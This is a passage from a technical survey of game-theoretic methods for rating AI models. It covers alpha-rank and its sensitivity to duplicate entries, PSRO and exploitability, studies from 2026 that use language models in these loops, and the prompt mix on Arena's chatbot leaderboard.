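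For the three Go programs at α = 1, takeovers by losing mutants are rare enough to ignore, so the population cycles through the programs. On each attempt, a Zen mutant has an 18% chance of replacing the value version, a policy-version mutant has a 63% chance of replacing Zen, and a value-version mutant has a 33% chance of replacing the policy version. In the long run, these three switches happen equally often, so each program's share is inversely proportional to its chance of being replaced. That gives 54% for the value version, 30% for the policy version and 16% for Zen. The value version has the largest share because only Zen beats it, and only narrowly.

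Other values of α give other answers:

| α (with m = 50) | Value version | Policy version | Zen |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 0.35 | 0.36 | 0.29 |
| 0.1 | 0.49 | 0.37 | 0.14 |
| 1 | 0.54 | 0.30 | 0.16 |
| 10 | 0.36 | 0.32 | 0.31 |
| Limit of large α | 0.33 | 0.33 | 0.33 |

At α = 0.01, selection is so weak that the order follows the average win rates, with the policy version first. With stronger selection the value version leads, and as α goes to infinity all three tie. Multiplying every payoff by ten has the same effect as multiplying α by ten, so at a finite α the ranking also depends on the units of the payoff matrix.

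### The limit of large alpha

Omidshafiei and colleagues remove this dependence by making α large. As α grows, the chance that a winning mutant takes over approaches one, however narrow its advantage, and the chance for a losing mutant approaches zero. Which program wins then matters, but the margin doesn't, so Zen's 60% win rate against the value version has the same effect as the policy version's 100% win rate against Zen. Each Go program loses to one of the other two, so the population leaves all three at the same rate and spends a third of its time on each.

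The choice between win rates and log-odds, which changed the Nash equilibrium for these programs, no longer matters because both scales have the same signs. A 100% win rate also needs no adjustment. But the scores contain no information about margins. If someone picked one of the three programs at random with these probabilities, an opponent who always chose the policy version would win 60% of the games, whereas no opponent can gain against the Nash equilibrium.

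In this limit, the *response graph* describes the whole process. It has a point for each model and an arrow from each model to every model that beats it. The population follows the arrows and eventually enters a *sink component*, a group of models in which the arrows lead from every member to every other but never out of the group. Models outside the sink components get a score of zero. Omidshafiei and colleagues call the movement within a sink component a Markov-Conley chain, after Charles Conley. His theorem splits any dynamical system into parts that recur and parts that the system only passes through on its way to them.

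If every pair of models has a winner, there can be only one sink component. If there were two, an arrow between their members would lead out of one of them, and no arrow can leave a sink component. The sink is therefore either a single model that beats all the others or a group of at least three. Among seven versions of AlphaGo, for example, the full version received the entire score. The other six all scored zero, so the scores don't rank them. Equilibrium shares have the same problem, but alpha-rank also has no payoff rating that could rank the remaining models.

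There can be several sinks when there are ties or when several players have different roles. With α infinite, the population would stay forever in whichever sink it entered first, so the scores would depend on the starting point. An analyst can avoid this by using a large but finite α, or by setting α to infinity and adding a small chance of moving against each arrow. For a finite α, Omidshafiei and colleagues recommend starting low and raising it exponentially until the ranking stops changing. *OpenSpiel* (2019), the paper on the games library, likewise calls for a "sufficiently high" value. In the Go example, the order settles long before the scores do. The value version is still ahead at α = 10, and the tie appears only in the limit.

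How much α affects the ranking depends on the pool. In a biased version of rock-paper-scissors that Omidshafiei and colleagues tested, paper ranked first at intermediate values of α, but all three moves scored equally at both extremes. The ranking of 56 snapshots of the chess program AlphaZero, taken during its training, stayed much the same across the whole range. The final snapshot ranked first with a score of 0.39, but one from 86% of the way through training ranked fifth, ahead of several later ones.

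### Why Omidshafiei and colleagues preferred it to Nash equilibrium

Alpha-rank extends easily to games with many players and games in which one player's gain isn't another's loss. Each role in the game gets its own population, and a state of the chain is a *profile* listing the model each population currently uses. Only one population changes at a time, and a mutant in that population succeeds if it does better than the resident against the models in the other roles.

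Omidshafiei and colleagues give three reasons why Nash equilibrium is much harder to use in such games. First, no efficient method is known for finding an equilibrium in general, and the problem is PPAD-complete, a class of problems that most computer scientists believe are intractable. Second, a game may have many equilibria with different payoffs, and there is no agreed way to choose one. Third, players who keep adjusting to one another often never reach an equilibrium and instead cycle or behave chaotically.

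The game "battle of the sexes" shows the problem of choosing between equilibria. Two people want to spend the evening together, but one prefers the opera and the other a film. Going to the opera together and going to the film together are both equilibria. Alpha-rank avoids this choice by giving each outcome a score of one half. Both outcomes are sinks, and the small chance of a losing move lets the populations pass between them.

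The stationary distribution is always unique, and finding it takes time that grows at most with the cube of the number of profiles. Six roles with four models each give 4,096 profiles. In that case 99.5% of the entries in the transition matrix are zero, which makes the calculation easier. But the number of profiles grows exponentially with the number of roles, and twelve roles with four models each would give nearly 17 million. *α^α-Rank* (2019) uses stochastic optimization to scale the method up.

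These are good reasons to prefer alpha-rank for four-player poker, but they matter little for an ordinary leaderboard of language models, which is a two-player zero-sum game whose equilibrium is easy to find and almost always unique. The remaining argument is about what a score should mean. Omidshafiei and colleagues describe Nash equilibrium as prescriptive, because it specifies how a rational player should choose, and alpha-rank as descriptive, because it identifies which choices survive when players imitate success. It isn't obvious that the imitation model describes anything that happens among language models. Users do switch to better models, but they hardly form uniform populations that one newcomer at a time can take over.

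The two methods may also agree in practice. Omidshafiei and colleagues compared alpha-rank with the maximum-entropy Nash equilibrium on the AlphaZero snapshots at each stage of training. Both methods gave most of the weight to the most recent snapshots but ordered some of them differently.

### Copies change the ranking

Adding a second copy of scissors to rock-paper-scissors changes the alpha-rank scores, and the flows show why. Call the copies S₁ and S₂. In the limit of large α:

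- Rock loses only to paper, so the population leaves rock in one way.
- Paper loses to both copies of scissors, so the population leaves paper in two ways.
- Each copy of scissors loses only to rock. The copies draw with each other, so the population may drift between them, but the drift is equal in both directions and cancels out.

Each of these routes has the same rate, because the three possible mutants are equally likely and a winning mutant always takes over. Let p be paper's share. The flow out of paper is 2p, and paper's only inflow comes from rock, so rock's share must be 2p. Each copy of scissors receives a flow of p from paper and sends its whole share on to rock, so each copy has a share of p. The shares add up to p + 2p + p + p = 5p, which must equal 1, so p is 0.2. Rock's share is therefore 0.4, and paper, S₁ and S₂ have 0.2 each.

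Alpha-rank gave each move one third before the copy of scissors was added. Adding it raises rock, which beats scissors, and lowers paper, which loses to scissors, even though no match-up has changed. Elo ratings shift in the same direction, while the Nash averages all stay at zero. With k copies of scissors, including the original, paper gets 1/(2k + 1) and rock gets k/(2k + 1), so ten copies would leave paper with less than 5%. Using separate populations for the two players reduces the effect, but with two copies rock still gets 0.36, paper 0.23 and each copy about 0.20.

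This happens because every entry in the pool is equally likely to supply the next mutant, so a model that loses to a duplicated opponent faces twice as many successful challenges. Merging exact copies beforehand avoids this, but near-copies still change the scores. If S₁ beats S₂ in 51% of their games, then at large α the population also moves from S₂ to S₁ when S₁ appears as a mutant. S₁'s score rises from 0.2 to 0.3 and S₂'s falls from 0.2 to 0.1, while rock and paper stay at 0.4 and 0.2. Marris and colleagues note that all the clone-invariant methods before their own relied on Nash equilibrium, which alpha-rank was designed to avoid.

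### How many matches the ranking needs

Only the direction of each arrow counts at large α, so a small error can change the scores greatly when a match-up is nearly even. In Balduzzi and colleagues' example, changing the win rates by at most about one percentage point breaks the three-model cycle, and the alpha-rank scores go from one third each to 1 for the first model and 0 for the other two.

Rowland, Omidshafiei and colleagues (2019), in *Multiagent Evaluation under Incomplete Information*, worked out how many matches are enough. They use the version with a separate population for each player, where an arrow depends on which of two models does better against the same opponents. Let d be the smallest such difference in payoff anywhere in the game, and let all payoffs lie between −M and M. If there are K players and |S| profiles, then every arrow is correct with probability at least 1 −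 δ when the number of matches for each profile exceeds

8M² ln(2|S|K/δ) / d²

For ten models in a two-player game, with payoffs as win rates minus one half and 95% confidence, this comes to about 1,800 matches per pair if the smallest difference is ten percentage points, and about 45,000 if it is two points. On Arena's overall board in October 2026, the leader's predicted win rates against the next 29 models all lay within about four points of each other. The smallest difference among those win rates would raise the requirement to roughly ten million votes per pair or more.

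This guarantee is for getting every arrow right, but a ranking can be usable without that. Rowland and colleagues also proved a bound on the error in the scores for finite α, but it is far too loose to be useful. The bound grows exponentially with α, and for a game with only nine profiles, one of its factors exceeds 10¹⁹. In their simulations, about 1,000 matches per profile gave reasonably accurate scores for ten agents playing simulated soccer and for a small three-player poker game. Higher values of α required more matches, as the theory predicts.

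An analyst can play fewer matches by choosing the informative ones. Rowland and colleagues' algorithm, *ResponseGraphUCB*, keeps a list of the comparisons that decide an arrow and a confidence interval for each payoff. It plays matches that bear on the unresolved comparisons, drops a comparison once its two intervals no longer overlap, and stops when the list is empty. If two payoffs are exactly equal, it may never stop, and no adaptive method can be guaranteed to stop in that case.

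The algorithm had trouble with the soccer agents. Ten agents produce 900 comparisons, and the stricter versions of the algorithm used all 100,000 matches they were allowed. Some of these versions also made more mistakes when Rowland and colleagues required higher confidence, because they used nearly all their matches on a few close comparisons and left the rest unresolved. In randomly generated games, looser confidence intervals cut the number of matches by about a factor of ten and produced few wrong arrows.

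When matches run out before all the arrows are certain, Rowland and colleagues can still put an interval around each model's score. They search the arrow directions that the data allow for those that give the model its highest and lowest possible scores. They adapted the calculation from work on PageRank, Google's method of ranking web pages, where site owners face a similar problem in choosing links to raise a page's rank.

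*Estimating α-Rank by Maximizing Information Gain* (Rashid, Zhang and Ciosek, 2021) presents a method that chooses each match by how much its result should reduce uncertainty about the final ranking. ResponseGraphUCB tries to determine the direction of every arrow, but many arrows have no effect on the scores. For example, once the full AlphaGo has clearly beaten every other version, further games among the losers can't change the scores. The information-gain method can skip such games and use prior knowledge about the payoffs. Rashid and colleagues report benefits over ResponseGraphUCB's confidence-interval rule.

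### Ranking algorithms that a language model wrote

Li, Schultz and colleagues (2026) used alpha-rank on a large scale in *Modular Discovery of General Game-Playing Algorithms with Large Language Models*. They wanted a single search algorithm that would play many different games well. To look for one, they used AlphaEvolve, a Google DeepMind system in which a language model proposes changes to a program and automatic tests score the results. The language model, Gemini 3.5 Flash, wrote new versions of Monte Carlo tree search, which chooses a move by simulating many possible continuations.

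Li and colleagues compared each new algorithm with 15 established ones on more than 400 games. For each game, they treated the 16 algorithms as the pool of models and computed alpha-rank with α set to infinity. In two-player games, each pair of algorithms played at least 100 times and took turns going first. For each three- or four-player game, they ran about 17,100 matches.

Scores from chess and poker are hard to average, so Li and colleagues treated each game as a voter whose ballot ranks the algorithms by their alpha-rank scores. Soft Condorcet Optimization then gives each algorithm a rating r between 0 and 1000. Each ballot that places algorithm a above algorithm b adds a penalty of 1/(1 + e^(rₐ − r_b)), which approaches zero as a's rating rises above b's and approaches one as it falls below. The optimizer searches for the ratings that minimize the sum of these penalties.

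The table compares the new algorithms' results, averaged over five independent runs of AlphaEvolve, with those of PUCT, the type of search that AlphaZero uses. Every algorithm had 50 milliseconds per move.

| Games | Number | New algorithms' rating | PUCT's rating | Share of games in which the new algorithm ranks above PUCT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Used during the search for algorithms | 50 | 509.3 | 503.9 | 65% |
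| Held out | 19 | 509.4 | 503.2 | 62% |
| Generated from written rules | 360 | 509.0 | 499.4 | 70% |
| With neural networks to guide the search | 17 | 508.9 | 508.1 | 53% |

The ratings look close because the method puts nearly all of them between 490 and 512, so the last column is more informative. On the first three sets, the new algorithms ranked above each of the 15 rivals in more than half of the games. With neural networks, the result against PUCT was a draw within the margin of error. It was also a draw when every algorithm got 1,000 simulations per move instead of a time limit. With the simulation limit, the runs varied more, and the algorithm from one run fell to seventh place on the held-out games.

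Each individual ballot is probably noisy. A win rate from 100 games has a standard error of about five points. If two algorithms' true win rates against some opponent differ by three points, the measured rates will be in the wrong order about a third of the time, and with α at infinity the resulting arrow counts as much as any other. Algorithms outside the sink components get almost no score, so their places on the ballot depend on the small chance of moving against the arrows. The pool also contains closely related algorithms, such as two versions of one self-tuning algorithm that differ in how many settings they adjust, and alpha-rank doesn't correct for them. Hundreds of ballots should average out much of the noise, but not any bias that these related algorithms introduce repeatedly across games. The lead on the 360 generated games is therefore much better supported than the order in any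 single game.

### Language models as the players

Li and colleagues ranked programs that a language model had written. Uses of alpha-rank on language models themselves are few and small.

The clearest example is *Verification Required* (Mahmud, Bagdasarian and Zilberstein, 2026), in which five language models played a game of persuasion. A sender knows some private facts, for example about a job applicant or a used car, and makes claims about them. A receiver can pay to check some of the claims and then estimates the facts. Each model played both roles, with 90 rounds for every pairing of sender and receiver. The roles have different payoffs that don't sum to zero, which gives alpha-rank a real advantage over Nash averaging.

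With 12 facts, alpha-rank put all its mass on one pair, Kimi K2 Thinking as sender and Gemini 3 Flash as receiver, which were best replies to each other. Bradley-Terry scores, which Mahmud and colleagues also reported, put the same two models first in their roles. With 24 facts, the best replies formed a cycle among two senders, Kimi K2 Thinking and Grok 4.1 Fast, and two receivers, Gemini 3 Flash and GPT-5 mini. The Bradley-Terry scores still put one model first in each role and didn't reveal the cycle. But the two receivers' average payoffs were 0.57 and 0.56, so some of the best replies in the cycle may rest on differences too small to establish with 90 rounds.

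*Self-evolving expertise in complex non-verifiable subject domains* (2025) applied alpha-rank to tournaments between language-model agents that took part in expert discussions. In each tournament, two agents shared the mass at high α. With a single population, two agents can't form a cycle of wins by themselves, so sharing the mass would mean that they drew with each other or that α was still too low to separate them.

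## Meta-games and policy-space response oracles

Nash averaging and alpha-rank rate only the models already in a table of results, while *policy-space response oracles* (PSRO), a training method, also searches for players missing from it. PSRO solves the table as a game, trains a new player to beat the solution, and adds that player to the table. Researchers use it mainly to produce strong players, but it can also test whether a high rating would hold after a new opponent is added.

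### Simulating a game instead of listing its strategies

PSRO builds on *empirical game-theoretic analysis*, which Wellman, Tuyls and Greenwald (2024) trace in *Empirical Game Theoretic Analysis* to studies of automated trading from around 2000. Textbook game theory requires a list of every strategy and payoff, which nobody can write for a market of bidding programs. Researchers instead pick a few strategies, simulate the match-ups many times, put the average payoffs in a table, and solve the table as a game. In one early study, a group at IBM analysed pricing and bidding games with up to twenty agents but only three strategies.

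Researchers came to use the method regularly to analyse the Trading Agent Competition, in which research groups entered trading programs they had written independently. One analysis helped explain why the 2003 supply-chain tournament was prone to ruinous price cutting. A language-model leaderboard is similar, since separate companies build the models and the analyst sees only how they perform against one another.

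Wellman and colleagues distinguish the *empirical game*, which is the table, from the *underlying game* it represents. The two differ because the simulator simplifies reality, the table covers only a few of the possible strategies, and its payoffs contain sampling error. On a leaderboard, more votes reduce the sampling error, but they can't show how the listed models would perform against an unlisted one.

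### The loop

Lanctot, Zambaldi and colleagues (2017) introduced PSRO in *A Unified Game-Theoretic Approach to Multiagent Reinforcement Learning*. A *policy* is a complete way of playing a game, such as a trained neural network. A *best response* is a policy that scores as high as possible against given opponents, and an *oracle* is any procedure for finding one. Starting from a small pool of policies, the method repeats four steps:

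1. Play the policies against each other and fill in the payoff table.
2. Compute a *meta-strategy*, which is a mixture of the policies in the pool.
3. Train a new policy against opponents drawn from that mixture.
4. Add the new policy to the pool.

Here is the loop for rock-paper-scissors, starting from rock alone and using the Nash equilibrium as the meta-strategy. As before, a win is worth ½ and a loss −½.

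| Round | Pool | Equilibrium of the pool | Best response | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Rock | Rock | Paper | ½ |
| 2 | Rock, paper | Paper | Scissors | ½ |
| 3 | Rock, paper, scissors | One third each | Any move | 0 |

In the second round, paper beats rock, so the equilibrium of the table of rock and paper is paper alone, and the best response to it is scissors. In the third round, no move gains anything against the equilibrium, so the loop stops.

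Two-player PSRO with the Nash equilibrium as its meta-strategy is the *double oracle* algorithm, which dates from 2003. Always using the newest policy as the meta-strategy gives self-play, which in this game cycles endlessly through rock, paper and scissors. Using an even mixture of everything in the pool gives a form of fictitious play, which is slower here. Against half rock and half paper, paper gains ¼ and scissors only breaks even, so the second round adds another copy of paper. Scissors becomes the only best response once the pool contains three copies of paper.

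Double oracle with exact best responses always reaches an equilibrium of a finite two-player zero-sum game, although it may have to add every strategy first, as it did here. In larger games the oracle is usually a reinforcement learning algorithm, which finds only an approximate best response.

Lanctot and colleagues were also concerned that a policy trained only against the equilibrium would fit those few opponents too closely. Their meta-strategies therefore give every policy in the pool some minimum probability. In Leduc poker, a small game with a six-card deck, PSRO became hard to exploit sooner than a neural-network version of fictitious play and won more from fixed, weaker opponents, but fictitious play ended up less exploitable.

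Another of their experiments shows that results against a narrow set of opponents can be misleading. They trained pairs of agents together in a laser-tag game, repeated the training with only the random seeds changed, and then matched agents from different runs. Average reward fell by 34% on one small map and by 72% on the largest of the three. With a parallel approximation of PSRO, the drops were 5.5% and 15%.

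### A model can look safe because an opponent is missing

Suppose the pool contained only rock and paper. The equilibrium would put all its weight on paper, which would have a Nash average of zero, while rock would have −½. Nothing in the pool could exploit paper. But scissors beats paper every time, and adding it to the pool gives rock and paper the same Nash average.

Balduzzi, Garnelo and colleagues (2019) make the general point in *Open-ended Learning in Symmetric Zero-sum Games* that an agent that seems to be dominated may belong to a cycle that the pool only partly contains. Without further assumptions about the game, a finite pool can't rule this out. In the Go example, if Zen had been left out, the equilibrium would have put all its weight on the value version of AlphaGo, because it beats the policy version.

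Training a best response is a way to look for the missing opponent, but the outcome depends on what the new policy trains against. Balduzzi and colleagues proposed a variant of PSRO in which each policy in the support trains only against policies that it beats or ties with. The variant was meant to produce a varied pool of specialists, and it outperformed ordinary PSRO in their two resource-allocation games.

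*Modelling Behavioural Diversity for Learning in Open-Ended Games* (2021) gives an example where this variant fails. It adds a fourth move, X, to rock-paper-scissors. An ordinary win is worth 1, and X earns ⅖ against each of the other three moves. When the pool contains rock, paper and scissors, the variant trains rock against an even mixture of rock and scissors. Rock earns ½ against that mixture and X earns only ⅖, so the training never leads to X. The same happens for paper and scissors, and the loop stops. Ordinary PSRO would find X because it trains against an even mixture of all three moves, against which X earns ⅖ and rock, paper and scissors each earn 0 on average.

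### Regret against an equilibrium

*Regret* puts a number on how much a player loses by choosing a particular policy. Let σ\* be an equilibrium of the pool and u(π, σ\*) the expected payoff of policy π against it. Then

regret(π) = max over π′ in the pool of u(π′, σ\*) − u(π, σ\*)

In an ordinary two-player leaderboard, the best payoff against the equilibrium is zero, so an agent's regret is its Nash average with the sign reversed. *A Meta-Game Evaluation Framework for Deep Multiagent Reinforcement Learning* (Li and Wellman, 2024) therefore describes Nash averaging as essentially regret measured at the maximum-entropy equilibrium. Regret also makes sense in games such as bargaining, where both players can gain.

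The exploitability of a mixture σ is a similar quantity, except that the maximum covers every policy in the underlying game:

exploitability(σ) = max over all π′ of u(π′, σ) − u(σ, σ)

If the maximum covered only the pool, this would be zero for any equilibrium of the pool. The difference between the two versions is the risk from opponents missing from the pool.

It also matters which mixture the analyst tests. Wang, Ma and Wellman (2021), in *Evaluating Strategy Exploration in Empirical Game-Theoretic Analysis*, give an example with three strategies and these payoffs for the row player:

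| | First | Second | Third |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 0 | −0.1 | −3 |
| Second | 0.1 | 0 | 2 |
| Third | 3 | −2 | 0 |

Suppose the pool contains only the first and third strategies. Its equilibrium is to play the third alone, but the missing second strategy gains 2 against that. An even mixture of the first and third is safer, because no strategy gains more than 1.5 against it. The safest mixture is about 41% the first and 59% the third, which limits any strategy's gain to 1.22.

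The same pool can therefore have an exploitability of 2, 1.5 or 1.22. A researcher who tests one training method by its equilibrium and another by its even mixture could conclude that the second had found better strategies, even if both had found the same ones. Wang and colleagues found this kind of comparison in several earlier papers, including one from their own group, and in the PSRO code published with OpenSpiel. They recommend using the same rule to pick the mixture from every pool.

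Ideally, that rule would select the least exploitable mixture, called the *minimum-regret constrained profile*. Its exploitability never rises as the pool grows, and it reaches zero exactly when the pool contains an equilibrium of the full game. But finding it is a difficult optimization problem that requires computing a best response to every mixture considered, so it is often impractical in large games.

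### Comparing two pools

Sometimes the question is which of two groups of agents is stronger. Balduzzi and colleagues answer it by having one player choose from pool P and the other from pool Q. If **A** is the table of payoffs for P's agents against Q's, and p and q are the equilibrium mixtures, the *relative population performance* of P against Q is

v(P, Q) = pᵀ**A**q

If P contains rock and paper, and Q contains paper and scissors, then at equilibrium P's player chooses rock one third of the time and paper two thirds, while Q's player chooses paper two thirds of the time and scissors one third. The value is −1/6, so P's player wins about 33% of games, counting each tie as half a win.

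The value is the same whichever equilibrium the analyst picks, and adding agents to a pool never makes that pool do worse. A company couldn't lower its score by entering a weak model, or raise it by entering copies of its own models. When a single rating per agent explains all the results, the comparison depends only on the best agent in each pool.

Relative population performance measures how well a pool does against a careful opponent, but does not measure how well it takes advantage of a careless one. In an example by Balduzzi and colleagues, a pool of ordinary rock-paper-scissors players ties with a softened pool whose winning moves win less reliably, because both can play an even mixture that nobody can exploit. But against an opponent who always plays rock, the ordinary pool's paper wins more often. The measure also compares the two pools only with each other, so both could still lose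 badly to an agent in neither.

### Rating training methods instead of single agents

Two training runs of the same algorithm can produce agents that behave very differently, so a result from one run may be weak evidence about the algorithm. Li and Wellman therefore treat the algorithm itself as the strategy in the meta-game. A player who chooses an algorithm plays an agent from one of its training runs, picked at random.

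The experiment compared 17 methods, including three simple hand-written rules, with ten random seeds for each. The game was a negotiation over three kinds of goods, in which each player privately values the whole collection at 10 points but may value the individual items differently. The players take turns proposing a division, and both get nothing if they never agree. One setting allowed ten rounds with no penalty for delay. The other allowed 30, but each round had a 12.5% chance of ending the talks, and the value of a deal shrank by 6.5% per round.

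Every pair of agents played 20,000 simulated games. Li and Wellman then resampled each method's ten seeds with replacement, averaged the payoffs over the resampled seeds, and solved the resulting 17-by-17 game for its maximum-entropy equilibrium. They repeated this a million times. The spread of the results indicates how much a method's regret depends on which training runs were in the sample.

The table shows some of the results. A low regret is good, and so is a high average payoff against all the methods.

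| Method | Regret, no delay penalty | Average payoff | Regret, delay penalty | Average payoff |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Regularized Nash dynamics with search | 0.002 | 6.16 | 0.000 | 6.15 |
| Search in training and play | 0.010 | 6.22 | 0.005 | 6.08 |
| Regularized Nash dynamics | 0.045 | 5.98 | 0.045 | 6.12 |
| Independent self-play with search | 0.480 | 6.09 | 0.450 | 5.82 |
| PSRO | 0.417 | 5.90 | 0.488 | 5.69 |
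| Never accept an offer | 1.801 | 4.02 | 4.542 | 2.69 |
| Always accept an offer | 3.189 | 3.77 | 1.918 | 4.35 |

In the first setting, independent self-play with search had the third-highest average payoff of the 17 methods but ranked only eighth by regret. It did well against weak methods that a sensible opponent would be unlikely to choose. The same four methods led the regret ranking in the same order in both settings, which Li and Wellman take as evidence that regret is better at identifying robust methods. But the two settings are versions of one game, and in the second, the same four also had the highest average payoffs. The 95% intervals of the top two methods also overlap heavily.

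PSRO itself came seventh in one setting and tenth in the other, so a method that builds its agents from equilibria doesn't necessarily do well when an equilibrium is used to evaluate them.

The two stubborn rules show how much a rating depends on the game. Refusing every offer was better than accepting every offer when there was no penalty for delay, but with a penalty it was the worst method, behind even random play. All these figures are regrets within the pool of 17 methods. Li and Wellman did not train an eighteenth method to beat the equilibrium, so the leading methods may have weaknesses that none of the others could exploit.

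### Language models inside the loop

Three studies from 2026 use a language model in PSRO. All three report exploitability or a similar metric, but they measure it against very different opponents.

The strictest test is in *Discovering Multiagent Learning Algorithms with Large Language Models* (Li, Schultz and colleagues, 2026), by the group that wrote the study of game-playing algorithms in the previous section. The researchers used AlphaEvolve to improve the rule that picks the meta-strategy. Gemini 2.5 Pro could rewrite the code that chose the mixture new policies train against and, separately, the code that chose the mixture whose exploitability the researchers reported. They evolved the code on four small games and tested it on 14 others, including versions of poker and liar's dice. The largest game had 347,810 distinguishable situations, few enough for a computer to go through the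 whole game and find an exact best response, so the reported exploitability is the true value for the full game.

After 100 rounds, the evolved method was among the three least exploitable on all 18 games in a comparison with standard methods. But it didn't need separate code for training and evaluation. When Li and colleagues used the evolved training rule for both, exploitability on the held-out games typically fell by about 5%. Using the evaluation rule for both made it about 3.5 times higher. They then wrote a much simpler method with a single rule for training and evaluation, which was about 13% less exploitable on held-out games than the evolved method.

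The warning by Wang and colleagues applies to the comparison with standard methods, because each method's exploitability is measured on a mixture that its own rule selected. The comparison is fair for judging the final mixtures, but it doesn't show that the evolved method found a better pool of policies, since some of its advantage may come from choosing a safer mixture.

*Code-Space Response Oracles* (Hennes, Li et al., 2026) used a language model to write the policies as programs. In each of 20 rounds, Gemini 2.5 Pro received the rules of the game and either the current opponents' code or a description of how they played. It then wrote a program to beat them. In the simplest version, it had one attempt. In another, it could revise a losing program up to ten times, and in a third, AlphaEvolve searched for improvements.

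The games were rock-paper-scissors over 1,000 throws and Leduc poker over 100 hands. Repetition matters because a program can learn an opponent's habits as it plays. The researchers measured exploitability as the largest average loss to any member of a fixed set of opponents. This set contained 43 programs from past competitions for rock-paper-scissors, but only three players for poker: a near-equilibrium strategy computed with the CFR+ algorithm, a player who always calls, and one who folds whenever possible.

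| Source of the best responses | Rock-paper-scissors: average result | Largest loss | Poker: average result | Largest loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Language model with AlphaEvolve | 50.5 | 25.2 | 49.3 | 4.4 |
| Language model with revisions | 99.3 | 31.6 | 43.8 | 9.8 |
| Language model, one attempt | 130.2 | 66.7 | 40.4 | 19.6 |
| Neural network trained by reinforcement learning | −108.9 | 423.2 | 13.3 | 58.4 |

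(The rows for revisions and for one attempt are from the runs in which the model saw descriptions of its opponents.)

More search made the programs harder to beat, although in rock-paper-scissors the gap between the first two rows is well within the variation between runs. Information about the opponents mattered even more. A model that wrote rock-paper-scissors programs without this information had a good average result of 135, but its largest loss was 614.

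The poker results are less impressive than they look. Hennes and colleagues report that the largest losses always came against the CFR+ strategy, and they call a loss of 4.4 chips competitive with CFR+. But playing against an equilibrium strategy is a poor way to find weaknesses, because the strategy isn't designed to exploit them. For example, a player who always chooses rock breaks even on average against the rock-paper-scissors equilibrium. A program that loses only 4.4 chips to a near-equilibrium player could lose far more to an opponent designed to beat it. The 43 rock-paper-scissors programs are a better test, because many of them try to predict their opponent's next move.

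The third study, *Game-Theoretic Co-Evolution for LLM-Based Heuristic Discovery* (Ke, Li and colleagues, 2026), pits a pool of programs that solve optimization problems, such as packing items into as few bins as possible, against a pool of programs that generate problem instances. The payoff, which solvers are meant to minimize and generators to maximize, is the percentage by which a solution falls short of a reference solution. In each of eight rounds, DeepSeek-V3.2 wrote a new solver to compete against the current mixture of generators and a new generator to compete against the current mixture of solvers.

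Ke and colleagues measured exploitability as the amount by which the new solver reduced the shortfall plus the amount by which the new generator increased it. This sum generally fell over the eight rounds. But the language model wrote the new solvers and generators, so a fall could mean that the pools had become robust or only that the model could not write stronger programs.

Results on standard benchmarks help decide between these explanations. The control was the same kind of program search with a fixed source of training problems. The table shows the average shortfall of each.

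| Benchmark | Fixed training problems | Evolving generators |
|---|---|---|
| Bin packing, hard instances, smallest items first | 40.0% | 12.5% |
| Bin packing, same type as the fixed training problems | 1.56% | 1.20% |
| Travelling salesman, more than 1,000 cities | 4.20% | 3.00% |
| Vehicle routing, the "X" instances | 25.7% | 13.7% |

The solvers had also improved on problems that neither pool had produced, so the fall in exploitability was not due only to the search failing. On the travelling-salesman benchmarks, the full method beat a version that kept only the latest solver and generator, which suggests that keeping the older ones was worthwhile.

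### Open-ended chat has no exact best response

Nobody can compute the true exploitability of a chat model, or of a mixture of them, because that would require going through every possible answer to every possible prompt. Leduc poker is small enough for a program to go through every situation. Its rules also determine the payoffs, whereas the winner between chat models depends on what voters prefer.

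What a developer could do is train a new model to win votes against the equilibrium mixture of a leaderboard and measure how often it wins. If σ is the mixture and π̂ the trained model, then

exploitability(σ) ≥ u(π̂, σ)

because the best possible response does at least as well as the one that training happened to find. If the new model wins 60% of its contests, the exploitability is at least 0.10. If it wins 50%, that could mean that the mixture is nearly unbeatable or that the training wasn't very good. The test can prove that a leader is beatable, but it can't prove that one is safe.

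Even the lower bound can be too high. A developer who trains 50 candidates and reports the one with the most votes will overstate its win rate, because that candidate was probably lucky as well as good. Measuring it again with new votes corrects this. If an automated judge replaces human voters, training may also produce answers that exploit the judge's biases. The lower bound would then apply to contests scored by that judge, but not necessarily to contests decided by people.

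Looking for the strongest challenger among existing models takes fewer resources. Similarly, when a game has no exact best response available, researchers often combine the policies from all the methods under comparison and search for the best deviation among them. Wang and colleagues found that a mixture with high regret in the full game can have low regret in such a combined pool. A chat leaderboard is also such a pool, so a model that no other model on the board beats may have faced only opponents that share its weaknesses.

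New releases also provide a rough test. On Arena's overall board in October 2026, the ratings implied a 53% chance that Gemini 4 Argon would beat the runner-up, Claude Opus 5.5. If the equilibrium had put all its weight on Opus before Argon arrived, its exploitability within the old pool would have been zero, but Argon's arrival would have shown that the true value was at least about 0.03.

The developer could also test the search by removing a strong model from the pool, training a response to the equilibrium of the rest, and checking whether the response gains at least as much as the removed model did. If it gains less, the search's failure to find a better response elsewhere is little evidence that none exists. Passing the test is more encouraging, though a response better than both models could still exist.

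## Adding prompts as a player

A win rate between two chat models is an average over the prompts that people happened to type. If half the visitors to a leaderboard had asked for poems instead of code, many of the win rates would be different, and so would any rating computed from them, whether Bradley-Terry or Nash average. One way to deal with this is to add a player to the game that chooses the prompt.

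### What people type

Jung, Lee and colleagues (2026) analysed 135,634 votes on 53 models in *Who Defines "Best"?*, using data that Arena collected between April and July 2025. About 30% of the prompts concerned programming and software, and the models' ranking changed with the kind of prompt. More than 1,000 prompts were only a greeting. Voters picked a winner in 79% of those battles, compared with 72.5% overall, although answers to a greeting hardly differ. The question of how many r's are in "strawberry" appeared 205 times, with small changes of wording.

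Arena's *Analysis of prompt freshness and benchmark contamination* reports that variants of "hi" make up 2.1% of its data and that trick questions, such as the strawberry question, become more common when a new model comes out. The site already limits the most frequent repeats. *Introducing Hard Prompts Category in Chatbot Arena* (2024), by LMSYS, the research group that started the site, describes a cap of about 25 occurrences on the most common 0.1% of prompts. A cap on exact repeats is less effective when the same question is worded in many ways. *The Leaderboard Illusion* (2025) reports high rates of identical and nearly identical prompts within a month, and substantial overlap between months.

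A rating with clone invariance for prompts would need no such cap. (A frequent prompt may also be one that many people want answered, and then ignoring its frequency loses information.)

### The king, the rebel and the prompt player

Balduzzi and colleagues' method for benchmarks already has a player who picks tasks and is rewarded when models score low. This doesn't suit a contest between two models, because a prompt that hurts one of them helps the other. Even on ordinary benchmarks, the player is rewarded for picking tasks that every model fails, which don't help compare models. Marris and colleagues argue that Arena is most naturally a game with three players, two who choose models and one who chooses the prompt, and that the prompt player should be rewarded more when the two models' results are further apart.

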